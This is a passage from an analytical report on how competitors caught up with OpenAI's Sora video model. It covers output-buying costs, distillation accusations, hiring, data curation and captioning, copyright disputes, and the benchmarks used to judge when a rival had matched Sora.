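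Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is small compared with the roughly 800,000 examples it had used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. But Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would have given DeepSeek a partial way around hidden chains of thought.

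The three Chinese companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions, and outsiders can't check the accusations without the account records. Even if all the accusations are true, they don't explain the lags after GPT-4 and Sora. Google and Anthropic, the first to match GPT-4, are not among the accused. MiniMax later published the video model H3, but Anthropic's complaint against the company concerned programming and the use of software tools.

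### The price of a million clips

Once a video model is on sale, a follower can pay for its outputs, but they are expensive. Google began selling Veo 3.1 to developers in October 2025 at a published price of $0.40 per second of video with sound. At that rate, one million ten-second clips would cost

1,000,000 × 10 × $0.40 = $4 million

which is 20 times the $200,000 that HPC-AI Tech reported for training Open-Sora 2.0. The clips would cost as little as the training run only at two cents a second. OpenAI charged $0.10 a second for the basic version of Sora 2, or $1 million for the same amount of video. That is no longer a useful guide to current prices, because OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close its developer service for Sora along with the app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

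A million clips would also be a small dataset, since HPC-AI Tech used 70 million in its first training stage alone. Buying 70 million five-second clips from Google at the Veo 3.1 rate would cost $140 million. A follower could more realistically buy clips for the last stage of training, where $200,000 would pay for 50,000 ten-second clips.

Consumer subscriptions were cheaper but had tight limits. When Sora went on sale, a $20 monthly subscription covered 50 low-resolution videos, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025). A million such videos would have taken 20,000 monthly subscriptions and cost $400,000, assuming OpenAI did not detect and block the accounts.

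Text is much cheaper than video, and more useful to a company that wants to copy a leader through its outputs. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output from GPT-4o, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $10,000.

### Staff moves between video teams

People who have built a model know which experiments failed, information that published papers often omit. Tim Brooks, who led Sora's development with Peebles, had worked on it since January 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Sora co-lead Tim Brooks joins Google*. He would have been an ideal source of such knowledge for a rival, but he didn't move to Google DeepMind until October 2024. Creative Collaboration's *A co-lead on Sora, OpenAI’s video generator, has left for Google* (2024) reported the move on 4 October, almost five months after Google announced Veo.

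Brooks's move therefore cannot explain how Google caught up with the first Sora. It probably had little effect on Veo 2 either, which Google announced about ten weeks after he left OpenAI. He could have contributed to Veo 3, which came out in May 2025, but the dates don't establish whether he did. According to Peters's *OpenAI Leadership Changes*, Peebles stayed at OpenAI until after the company decided to discontinue Sora.

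ByteDance had earlier hired Jiang Lu from Google, where he had most recently led VideoPoet, a video generator introduced in December 2023. Pandaily's *Jiang Lu, Head of Google’s VideoPoet Project, Joined TikTok* reported his move around the time of the Sora preview, so ByteDance had probably begun recruiting him before it saw Sora. VideoPoet also used a different approach from Sora's, generating video one token at a time.

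ByteDance hired Jiang but was not among the first companies to match Sora. It took a clear lead only with Seedance 2.0 in 2026, after Jiang had left for Apple. TMTPost (2025) also reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined in early 2025 to lead ByteDance's Seed team. He arrived about a year before Seedance 2.0, so he could have influenced it.

Luma's hiring fits the first catch-up better. AIM Research attributes Dream Machine to access to H100s and the arrival of a chief scientist who had led image and video generation at NVIDIA. He had general experience with such models but had not worked on Sora.

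Language model developers also hired from one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, yet Anthropic took almost a year after GPT-4's announcement to match it. Experienced staff may be necessary for catching up, but hiring does not explain why video capabilities spread faster. Casual talk among Silicon Valley engineers, which Lambert described in Interconnects, could have spread some of the same knowledge without anyone changing jobs. That would have helped Luma, which is based in Silicon Valley, more than Kuaishou in Beijing, yet Kuaishou showed its model first.

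## Where the training video came from

Unlike Luma, Kuaishou had a short-video app full of clips from its own users. Google, ByteDance and Meta also ran large video platforms in 2024, but OpenAI did not. The companies with exclusive data were therefore the ones following OpenAI, whereas such data normally protects a leader from imitators.

Private video collections could help several followers at once because the collections are largely interchangeable. A model learns how water splashes or how people walk from a very large number of examples, and it can learn much the same things from YouTube clips as from TikTok clips. Platform owners would also have had an advantage over firms like Luma if a competitive model needed more video than those firms could get elsewhere.

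### How much video a competitive model needed

Meta trained *Movie Gen* on roughly 100 million clips and a billion still images. The clips were 4 to 16 seconds long, so they totaled between 110,000 and 440,000 hours. NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours of raw video, according to its report *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), and cut it into roughly 100 million clips for the main training and 10 million for fine-tuning. No clip was longer than a minute, so the main set contained at most about 8% of the raw video.

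Alibaba, in *Wan* (2025), and Tencent, in *HunyuanVideo* (2024), are less precise about their totals.

| Model | Training material | Stated origin of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Gen | About 100 million clips and 1 billion images | Subjects described, sources not named |
| HunyuanVideo | Five sets of video, the last with about 1 million clips, and billions of images | Not named, but Tencent says it followed EU data-protection principles |
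| Wan 2.1 | Billions of videos and images together | Internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data |
| Cosmos | About 100 million clips, plus images | Proprietary collections and public internet video |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 70 million clips | Not named |

A collection much larger than this helps less than its size suggests, because developers limit how much they take of any one subject. A platform owner with an enormous number of dance videos, for example, would leave most of them out. Meta groups similar clips and picks each clip with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of its group's size, so a group with 100 times as many clips contributes only 10 times as many to the training set. Tencent also sorts its clips into about 10,000 groups to balance the subjects.

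### From raw video to training clips

*Open-Sora 2.0* describes how HPC-AI Tech reduced a large video collection to three progressively smaller sets. The company first deleted broken files and any video that was shorter than 2 seconds, ran at fewer than 16 frames per second, had lost too much detail to compression, or was more than three times as long in one direction as in the other. It then split the videos at the cuts between shots, which it found with a free program called FFmpeg. Without this step, a model could learn that one scene suddenly turns into another. NVIDIA gives the example of a conversation in a New York kitchen followed by lions chasing zebra. HPC-AI Tech also cropped black borders, divided long shots into pieces of at most 8 seconds, and discarded shots shorter than 2 seconds.

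Five filters then score each clip.

| Filter | How it scores a clip | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | A small network rates the first, middle and last frames, and the filter averages the ratings | Unattractive clips |
| Motion score | FFmpeg measures how much the picture moves | Nearly static clips and extremely busy ones |
| Blur detection | The program OpenCV checks five frames for sharp edges, and the majority decides | Blurred clips |
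| Text detection | The program PaddleOCR finds writing and adds up the area it covers | Clips with a lot of text on screen |
| Camera jitter detection | The program PySceneDetect measures the average change from one frame to the next | Shaky footage |

HPC-AI Tech tightened its filter thresholds between training stages, which cut the dataset from 70 million clips in the first stage to 10 million in the second and 5 million in the last, high-resolution stage. The company does not report how many clips each filter removed.

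A follower could copy most of this. All five filters use free software, and Meta and Tencent use some of the same programs. Instructions had also been published before the Sora preview, in the Stable Video Diffusion paper that Stability AI released in November 2023. *UltraVideo* (2025), which presents a high-resolution video dataset, credits that paper with a comprehensive account of how to cut, caption and filter video on a large scale.

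Human judgement took more work to reproduce. Tencent's annotators chose the million clips for HunyuanVideo's last training stage, judging colour, lighting, layout and motion quality. Alibaba had people rate samples from 1 to 5, then trained a model on their ratings to score the rest.

Alibaba also removes AI-generated images, because it found that they can make a model significantly worse even when they are less than 10% of the data. A follower that filled its main dataset with a rival's output would therefore have risked harming its own model.

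The filters reject much of what people upload to platforms. Alibaba excludes shaky amateur footage and reduces the share of chats and interviews, which contain little motion. Meta prefers landscape video because it tends to be longer, steadier and better looking. For Movie Gen, 80% of the high-resolution set was landscape. Clips on TikTok and Kuaishou are mostly vertical and often have text over the picture. ByteDance and Kuaishou therefore had less usable video than the size of their platforms suggests, though probably still more than enough.

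### Captions written by models

A text-to-video model trains on clips paired with descriptions, but most video has no useful description. For example, a video of a child running along a beach while the camera follows might be titled only "Our holiday, day 3". *CogVideoX* (2024), which introduced the open model of the same name, therefore used models to write captions for its clips. Alibaba also used models to write captions because it found the text on the original web pages too simple.

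OpenAI also used this technique, called recaptioning, for Sora, and it was public before the preview. In 2023, OpenAI had shown with its image generator DALL-E 3 that a model follows prompts much better after training on detailed, machine-written captions.

NVIDIA's procedure is typical. A vision-language model with 13 billion parameters receives eight evenly spaced frames from a clip and an instruction to describe the visual and narrative elements in detail. Its captions average 97 words. With optimized software, one H100 can caption 1.96 clips per second, so 100 million clips would take

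100,000,000 ÷ 1.96 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 14,000 GPU-hours

or about $28,000 at $2 an hour. With standard software the same work would cost about $265,000, more than HPC-AI Tech spent on training Open-Sora 2.0. Recaptioning turned unlabelled video into training data at a price that a start-up could afford.

OpenAI's own language model helped at least one competitor caption its training video. CogVideoX's developers had GPT-4 combine captions of individual frames into a description of the whole clip. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on GPT-4's summaries to do the same job more cheaply at scale. Keeping Sora closed did not stop competitors from using GPT-4 this way.

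Machine-written captions describe motion less well than they describe objects. A caption may mention a dog running but leave out that it speeds up, turns left and jumps, which Hu and colleagues call the annotation gap. Alibaba found that even GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro struggled to identify camera angles and movements, so it labelled a set of videos itself to train a better captioning model. Tencent trained a separate classifier that recognizes 14 kinds of camera movement, and Meta trained one that recognizes 16. A developer that labelled movement well could give users more control over a clip than competitors with the same footage.

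### Companies with and without a video platform

A platform owner doesn't need to download video from a competitor's website, and it may have the original files and records of what people watched. Owners disclose little about how they use these advantages. ByteDance says the video for *Seedance 1.0* (2025) came from "diverse public and licensed repositories", a description that doesn't specify how much came from TikTok or its Chinese counterpart, Douyin.

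Companies that owned video platforms did not consistently catch up with Sora sooner than those that didn't. Google and Kuaishou were first, but Luma and Runway, which had no platforms, followed Kuaishou within two weeks. Meta owned Facebook and Instagram but did not present Movie Gen until October 2024, and ByteDance took even longer to become a leading developer.

Documents show how Runway could make up for not having a video platform of its own. In July 2024, 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* described an internal spreadsheet of training data for Gen-3 that listed thousands of YouTube videos and pirated films. The spreadsheet, which a former employee leaked, according to VentureBeat, included the channels of Disney, Netflix and Sony. Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on 'thousands' of YouTube videos* adds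 that a separate list had 14 links to other sources, such as an unauthorized archive of Studio Ghibli films.

404 Media also tested Gen-3 by entering the names of YouTubers from the spreadsheet, and the model generated people who looked very much like them. Runway's older Gen-2 responded to the same names with unrelated images, such as generic men in suits. This is good evidence that Runway added videos of these people to its training data after Gen-2. The company may still have filtered out some of the videos on the list, as PetaPixel's *Runway Trained Its Video AI By Scraping Popular Photography YouTubers* (2024) points out. Runway did not reply to 404 Media's questions but apparently began to block the names.

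Google, which was an investor in Runway, says that AI companies break YouTube's terms if they train on its videos. Whether or not the terms prohibit such training, they did not prevent a competitor from getting the videos.

NVIDIA collected video in a similar way. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping 'A Human Lifetime' of Videos Per Day* describes internal messages about the project that became Cosmos. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), most of the video came from YouTube, and NVIDIA's staff downloaded it with a free tool through changing Amazon cloud addresses. An 80-year lifetime is about 700,000 hours. At that rate per day, NVIDIA could have gathered its 20 million hours in a month, so collecting the data need not have delayed a follower for long.

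No similar leak has revealed where Luma or Lightricks got their video. Luma may have scraped it, licensed it or done both. Luma matters more to the argument because it had the first public product comparable to Sora. Lightricks's models remained well behind the leaders, perhaps because of a shortage of good data or a smaller training budget. Most of what outsiders know about MiniMax's data comes from the film studios that are suing the company.

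### Text for GPT-4 and problems for o1

Developers trying to match GPT-4 also had plenty of data. OpenAI said it had trained the model on public and licensed text, and Meta trained the first LLaMA family entirely on text that anyone could obtain. Text is in some ways easier to use than video, because the next word serves as the label and nobody has to write a caption. Companies had to pay people to compare answers for the final stage of training, but they could all hire people to do this.

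A shortage of data could have slowed Sora's rivals or GPT-4's, but neither group faced a serious one. Plentiful video therefore can't explain why Sora's rivals were faster.

Training a reasoning model like o1 depends much less on data volume, because the model writes its own solutions and a program can check them. If it tries each of 10,000 problems 16 times, it produces 160,000 attempts to learn from. The AIME supplies only 30 new problems a year, but many more come from other competitions and textbooks, and programming tasks often come with tests. A program can also generate unlimited problems, such as the number puzzles that the Berkeley group used to reproduce DeepSeek's result.

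Good problems may still be hard to find, and a checker that accepts wrong answers reinforces the model's errors. But OpenAI did not own the world's mathematics problems or videos. None of its three leads depended on data that its main rivals could not replace.

### The studios' copyright claims

People can often tell from a clip what a video model trained on. They can recognize Darth Vader in any scene, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel may never quote it. The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video* notes that developers find it harder to hide a video model's training data than a chatbot's, and film studios have used such clips as evidence.

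Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California in September 2025, accusing it of pirating their intellectual property (Bloomberg Law, *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax*, 2025). They complained that its Hailuo AI service generated characters such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Shrek. MiniMax had advertised the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", which *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) treats as inviting legal action from Hollywood.

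The case has moved slowly. On 19 December, the judge threatened to dismiss it because 90 days had passed since the filing. The studios replied that delivering the legal papers in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. In the latest reported step, on 1 May 2026, the studios argued that MiniMax should not be able to "wish away" their claims (MLex's *Disney, Universal, Warners say Chinese AI company must face US copyright claims* (2026)). Three months later, MiniMax released H3 and its weights.

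The studios reacted faster to Seedance 2.0. ByteDance launched it on 12 February 2026, and the next day Disney sent a letter accusing the company of training on its works without compensation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Paramount, Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony also sent letters. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a large AI company. In Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'* (2026), the MPA calls the unauthorized use of copyrighted material a "feature, not a bug" of Seedance.

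ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) mentions rumours that the complaints delayed Seedance's developer service, which ByteDance had planned to open on 24 February. On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement on copyright protection for ByteDance's video and image models. Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026) describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that newer versions of the models include stronger safeguards and that the two sides will keep working on them.

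Safeguards limit what customers can generate but do not remove what a model has already learned. The agreement, as reported, does not settle whether ByteDance had the right to train on the studios' films.

These disputes came too late to affect how rivals first caught up with Sora. The studios sued MiniMax 15 months after Luma and Kuaishou had released their models, and serving the court papers alone could take longer than the four months those rivals had needed. Copyright could still make some material exclusive in future. Disney had planned to license its characters to OpenAI for use in Sora, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*, but OpenAI closed the service soon afterwards.

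### Platform data and the later Chinese lead

The Next Web reported that by August 2026, nine of the ten highest-rated text-to-video models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard came from Chinese companies. Google's model ranked first. Of the other nine, Alibaba made four, Kuaishou two, and ByteDance, MiniMax and Skywork one each.

The link between owning a video platform and having a strong video model is clearer in this ranking than in the events of 2024. Google, Kuaishou and ByteDance had four of the ten models, and the total rises to eight if Alibaba's streaming site, Youku, counts as a platform. Their video may also have become more valuable as the models improved, because developers now want long clips with speech and sound effects, and the video on these platforms comes with its original sound.

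But the same companies also have far more money and computing power than most start-ups, so the ranking doesn't show how much their data helped. ByteDance already owned TikTok and Douyin in early 2024, when it admitted that its video tool was far behind the leading models. Something else, such as its staff, its methods or its spending on training, must have changed before it took the lead with Seedance 2.0.

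MiniMax's success is the main reason to doubt that platform data was decisive, even in 2026. The company had no large video platform, yet by October its H3 model was level with Seedance 2.5 in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video votes. If the studios' accusations are true, MiniMax compensated partly by using their films without permission, much as Runway had apparently done two years earlier.

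## How quality was judged, and what counted as caught up

MiniMax's H3 is considered level with Seedance 2.5 because people who watched pairs of clips rated the two models about equally. Most claims that one video model has caught up with another depend on such judgements, whereas the rivals of GPT-4 and o1 were tested on exam questions.

Loose evaluation could explain the short lag in video in two ways. A follower could appear to have caught up while its model is still worse, in which case part of the short lag is a measurement error. The follower could also have less to build, because if customers and investors judge a model by a few attractive seconds, a company can succeed without reproducing the hardest parts of Sora. The short lag is then real, but it applies to a smaller capability. In either case, a stricter test should show the follower behind the leader. If it doesn't, loose evaluation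 is probably not what made the lag short.

### Automatic scores

VBench, which researchers introduced in late 2023, scores video models automatically on 16 dimensions. Seven concern the picture and its movement, such as flicker and sharpness. The other nine concern the prompt, for example whether two requested objects both appear. To check that a subject keeps its appearance, the software uses a vision network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. Picture quality counts for four times as much as matching the prompt:

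total = (4 × quality score + prompt score) ÷ 5

Sora's total is (4 × 85.51 + 79.35) ÷ 5 = 84.28. The table compares it with other models whose clips the benchmark's own team generated. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Date of entry | Total | Prompt score | Smooth motion | Amount of motion | Multiple objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | August 2025 | 85.06 | 82.49 | 99.16 | 72.43 | 82.20 |
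| Sora | January 2025 | 84.28 | 79.35 | 98.74 | 79.91 | 70.85 |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | July 2025 | 83.69 | 76.11 | 98.30 | 65.46 | 69.58 |
| Luma Dream Machine | January 2025 | 83.61 | 84.17 | 99.35 | 44.26 | 82.63 |
| Kling 1.6 | May 2025 | 83.40 | 76.99 | 99.13 | 62.22 | 63.99 |
| Gen-3 Alpha | July 2024 | 82.32 | 75.17 | 99.23 | 60.14 | 53.64 |

The totals are very close, with less than three points between Veo 3 and Gen-3 Alpha, which Runway released almost a year earlier. Several dimensions leave little room for improvement. For example, every model in the table scores above 98% for smooth motion. A clip with almost no motion also scores well on smoothness, flicker and consistency. The models differ much more in how often their clips contain substantial motion, which was 80% of the time for Sora and 44% for Dream Machine. Dream Machine made up for this by matching prompts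 better than Sora did.

The same model's score can vary by a point or so depending on how it is tested. When the benchmark's team tested Alibaba's Wan 2.2, using a language model to rewrite the prompts raised the total from 82.61 to 84.23, about as much as the difference between Kling 1.6 and Veo 3. The smallest version of Wan 2.1, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 83.31 when the benchmark's team generated the clips and 84.26 when Alibaba did, and the higher score would put it level with Sora.

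With scores this close, the measured lag depends almost entirely on how small a gap counts as a match. Among the models the benchmark's team sampled itself, the first to qualify under each rule were:

| Largest gap to Sora that counts as a match | First model to qualify | Entry date | Days after the Sora preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Gen-3 Alpha | 25 July 2024 | 161 |
| 1 point | MiniMax Video-01 | 1 October 2024 | 229 |
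| None | Veo 3 | 6 August 2025 | 538 |

These dates show when the team added a model, which could be months after its release. Veo 3, for example, had been out since May. Even so, for the same scores, the strictest rule gives a lag more than three times as long as the loosest one. None of the rules is obviously right, because the benchmark does not show how large a difference in score a viewer would notice.

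*VideoGen-Eval* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) criticized existing automatic tests more generally. It found that their prompts were too simple to show what the newest models can do, that their scores were out of line with human preferences, and that their fixed measuring programs worked poorly on clips unlike those they were designed for. Its own system uses a language model to break each prompt into parts, then a multimodal model to judge the clip.

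### Blind votes

A voting site avoids these problems by asking people directly. The Elo ratings that Artificial Analysis publishes use a system devised for chess. On the standard scale, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>) ÷ 400</sup>)

In June 2026, Seedance 2.0 had 1211 points for video with sound and Kling 3.0 Omni had 1099. The difference is 112 points, so

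P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−0.28</sup>) = 1 ÷ 1.525 ≈ 66%

In the original chess system, ratings change after each result. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points, where K is a fixed number and P is the winner's predicted chance of winning, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. With K set at 32, Kling would gain 21 points if it beat Seedance and lose 11 if Seedance won. A voting site can also calculate all the ratings at once by finding the numbers that best fit every vote so far.

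The ratings are fairly precise. Seedance 2.0's rating came from 8,194 comparisons, and both its rating and Kling's have a 95% margin of error of 9 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between about 99 and 125 points, so voters should prefer Seedance 64% to 67% of the time. Votes can therefore distinguish models that would get almost the same total score from an automatic measure.

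But the votes, though precise, measure something narrow. Whether Alibaba had matched ByteDance or overtaken it depended on whether the clips had sound. On the leaderboard with sound, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 tied at 1211 points. Without sound, HappyHorse led 1357 to 1273, so voters should prefer it about 62% of the time.

An Elo rating also measures models only against each other. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win rates unchanged, and two equally bad models would have the same rating. In January 2026, The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* reported that none of the videos from the leading AI platforms showed the dance the reporters had requested. A voter comparing two such clips would still have to pick one, probably for its picture quality or how graceful the movement looked.

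### Developers' own comparisons

Developers often run their own blind comparisons when they release a model. *Open-Sora 2.0* describes one in which ten professional evaluators compared clips from 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. They judged visual quality, how well the clip matched the prompt, and whether the motion was consistent and physically plausible. The developer, HPC-AI Tech, generated only one clip per prompt with each model, so it could not pick its best results. It reports that Open-Sora 2.0 beat each competitor on at least two of the three criteria.

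One hundred prompts are too few to show which of two closely matched models is better. If the models were equally good and each prompt produced one clear winner, either could win anywhere from 40 to 60 prompts by chance. Using ten evaluators reduces the effect of individual taste, but it can't correct for a model's bad luck with a particular prompt, because all ten saw the same clips.

The choice of competitors matters too. The evaluators compared Open-Sora 2.0 with Gen-3 Alpha, Luma's Ray2, HunyuanVideo and Step-Video-T2V. Gen-3 Alpha was nine months old, and the test did not include Sora, which had been on sale for three months. HPC-AI Tech compared its model with Sora only on VBench, where it reports trailing by 0.69 points. On VBench's own leaderboard, Open-Sora 2.0 scores 84.34, which is 0.06 points ahead of Sora, but HPC-AI Tech supplied the clips. Both differences are smaller than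 the gain Wan's small model made when Alibaba supplied the clips.

Part of Open-Sora 2.0's score is also due to FLUX, which generates the opening frame, so viewers judging visual quality are partly judging FLUX's output. HPC-AI Tech credits this use of FLUX for Open-Sora 2.0's lead over other open models on the benchmark.

Meta ran a larger test for Movie Gen in October 2024, with about 1,000 prompts. It reported a net win rate, the percentage of comparisons its model won minus the percentage it lost. Movie Gen's was about 61 against Dream Machine, 35 against Gen-3 Alpha, 8 against Sora and 4 against Kling 1.5. If there were no ties, a net win rate of 8 would mean Movie Gen won 54% of the comparisons.

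Sora was still closed, so Meta could not generate clips with it and used the ones OpenAI had published, which OpenAI had presumably chosen for their quality. Loose evaluation can therefore also work against a follower. Until December 2024, anyone comparing a rival with Sora could judge Sora only by the clips OpenAI had chosen to publish, while customers of Luma and Runway also saw the failures those models produced.

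The Movie Gen result also conflicts with the later user preferences that Epoch AI relied on, which favoured Sora. Meta tested against the previewed Sora clips, while users voted on the released model, so the results could both be correct. Meta's choice of prompts may also have favoured its own model. Google later tested Veo 2 on Meta's prompts, which at least prevented Google from choosing prompts that suited Veo.

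### Tests of physical realism

A clip can look excellent and still show something physically impossible. VideoPhy-2 (2025), by Hritik Bansal and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google, tests for this with prompts about some 200 actions, many of them sports or the use of objects. People rated each clip from 1 to 5 on two measures, how well it matched the prompt and its physical common sense. A clip passed only if it scored at least 4 on both.

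On a test that required more than an attractive picture, the open-weight follower Wan 2.1 passed 32.6% of the time and Sora passed 23.3%. Both models still did poorly, and Wan 2.1 passed only about 22% of the time on the hardest prompts.

Physics-IQ, which Saman Motamed and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT published in January 2025, compares generated clips with real ones. The researchers filmed 66 physical events, such as falling dominoes and mixing liquids, twice each from three angles. A model receives the beginning of an event and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how much things move. A generated clip scores 100% if it matches the real one at least as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other.

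No model reached 30% at predicting what would happen. Starting from a single still image, Sora scored about 10%, the lowest of the eight versions tested, and Runway's Gen-3 scored about 23%. Yet Sora's clips were the hardest for a vision-language model to tell from real footage. The comparison is a little unfair to Sora, which OpenAI had presented mainly as a text-to-video model.

These results count against the idea that loose evaluation hid a large gap. Runway had been selling Gen-3 since July 2024. If it changed the model little before the test, a rival at least matched Sora on this measure within about six months of Sora's preview. Neither test shows a rival trailing Sora because it had learned only to make attractive pictures.

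However, both tests used the released Sora, which may have been weaker than the previewed version. No independent researcher gave the previewed Sora and the models of June 2024 the same prompts, so whether Veo, Kling or Dream Machine matched the preview will probably remain unknown.

Later tests separate appearance from understanding more systematically. *VBench-2.0* (2025) goes beyond what its developers call superficial faithfulness to test physics, common sense, human bodies, creativity and how precisely users can control the result. It relies largely on language and vision-language models, rather than fixed measuring programs, to assess each clip. These models make harder questions possible, but they also make mistakes of their own, as Alibaba found with camera movements.

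WorldReasonBench, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, tests whether a model can continue a scene sensibly. In an example from The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, the model receives a picture of an apple on a branch and an instruction to drop the apple. The article concludes that Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 all make impressive clips, but that visual quality and understanding of the world are separate achievements.

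### An easier target

The first followers made shorter clips than Sora. Observers still treated Luma's Dream Machine as a close competitor, although its clips lasted about five seconds and Sora's lasted up to a minute. Because observers accepted shorter clips, Luma needed less computing power to be seen as competitive.

Luma could compete without misleading anyone, because a user who wants a five-second shot for an advertisement does not need a one-minute video. OpenAI, the leader, also found that it could sell shorter videos than it had demonstrated, and it limited the released Sora to 20 seconds.

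People who make longer videos set a higher standard. According to a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, every model looks ready for Hollywood at its launch event, but creators complain that a lead actor's face changes between shots, noodles look unconvincing and writing on signs is garbled. The reviewers compared Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 by how reliably each produced a usable clip, and also considered generation speed and failed attempts.

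Whether a model has caught up therefore depends partly on how often it produces a usable clip. Suppose two models each cost $1 per attempt, and one produces a usable clip half the time while the other does so one time in five. A usable clip then costs $2 on average from the first and $5 from the second, even if their best clips look identical. A launch reel doesn't show this difference, and a blind vote on one clip from each model captures only part of it.

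### Exams, mathematics and code

Rivals of GPT-4 faced a broader set of tests, many with definite answers. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 85% has a sampling error of only about 0.6 points either way. Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points below GPT-4 in the same format, so the gap was too large to be chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 automatically checked programming problems, Gemini Ultra scored 74.4%, above the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

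A single test, even a strict one, can make a model seem to have caught up before it has. In August 2023, just over five months after GPT-4's release, the search start-up Phind adapted one of Meta's open models and reported 69.5% on HumanEval, slightly above GPT-4's published score. But the model had 34 billion parameters and specialized in programming, and few people would have said that it matched GPT-4 in general. Many other tests, in law, science, history and mathematics, made that claim hard to sustain. Video had no comparably broad set of accepted tests to show when a model did only one thing well.

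The AIME, the mathematics exam used to compare reasoning models, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview was ahead of o1-preview by the equivalent of about two problems, which is weaker statistical evidence than several thousand votes. The exam had also been public since February 2024, so problems or solutions could have entered training data.

The advantage of AIME is that a model gets no credit for a persuasive wrong answer. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. DeepSeek also reported R1's results on other tests, alongside those of the o1 version OpenAI released in December 2024. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for o1. In programming contests, R1 did better than 96.3% of human competitors, and o1 did better than 96.6%. R1 was further behind on difficult science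 questions, scoring 71.5% compared with o1's 75.7%.

DeepSeek caught up with o1 in about four months on tests with clear answers, so a short lag doesn't require loose evaluation. Loose evaluation may still explain part of the difference in lag between Sora and GPT-4. If observers had judged language models by how well their answers to a few ordinary questions read, they would have declared one equal to GPT-4 long before Gemini Ultra.

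Language tests provide much more information than video tests, as Epoch AI's search for very large training runs shows. When developers did not disclose enough about how they trained a language model, Epoch estimated the computing power used from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose computing power it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch said it could not do the same for video because there are "no standardized benchmarks for frontier image and video models".

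### The Hong Kong comparison of October 2026

Researchers led by Professor Jack Jiang at the University of Hong Kong's business school rated video models on six qualities: visual consistency, physical realism, appearance, following instructions, sound quality, and how well the sound fits the picture. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad reports that they rated 12 models, and Inc. Russia reports that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Pro came first on all six qualities.

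| Model | Video, out of 5 | Video and sound, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Pro | 3.84 | 3.86 |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.47 | 3.51 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 3.27 | 3.35 |

This ranking agrees with the blind votes. Based on the models' June ratings on Artificial Analysis, voters should prefer Seedance 2.0 to Veo 3.1 about 66% of the time and to Sora 2 Pro about 69%. Seedance also led on physical realism, so voters probably preferred it for more than attractive pictures. But the study does not show who led the field when it came out. By October 2026, ByteDance and Google had released newer models, and OpenAI had closed Sora.

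The researchers also tested how the models responded to requests involving misinformation, violence, discrimination, crime and copyright infringement. MiniMax's Hailuo-2.3 ranked first for safety but only ninth for video quality, while Seedance ranked sixth for safety. A company could therefore have caught up on one measure and still be well behind on the other.

Jiang told the Chinese business newspaper Yicai in November that Chinese models' relative advantage was greater in video than in reasoning and image understanding, which his laboratory had tested earlier. In October 2025, HKU (2025) had reported that American language models generally led in advanced reasoning in Chinese. Because the two studies were a year apart, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the field and how much from the progress Chinese developers made in the meantime.

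## Who entered, who paid, and why OpenAI left

OpenAI decided to close Sora two years after previewing it, while most of its rivals stayed and new ones kept arriving. The last part of the usual explanation for the short lag in video is that many funded companies are trying to match the leader.

### How many companies tried

By March 2025, a little over a year after OpenAI previewed Sora, at least 17 other developers had shown text-to-video models.

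| Type | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and smaller software firms | Runway, Luma, Pika, Shengshu, MiniMax, Zhipu AI (CogVideoX), StepFun, Genmo, Lightricks, HPC-AI Tech | 10 |
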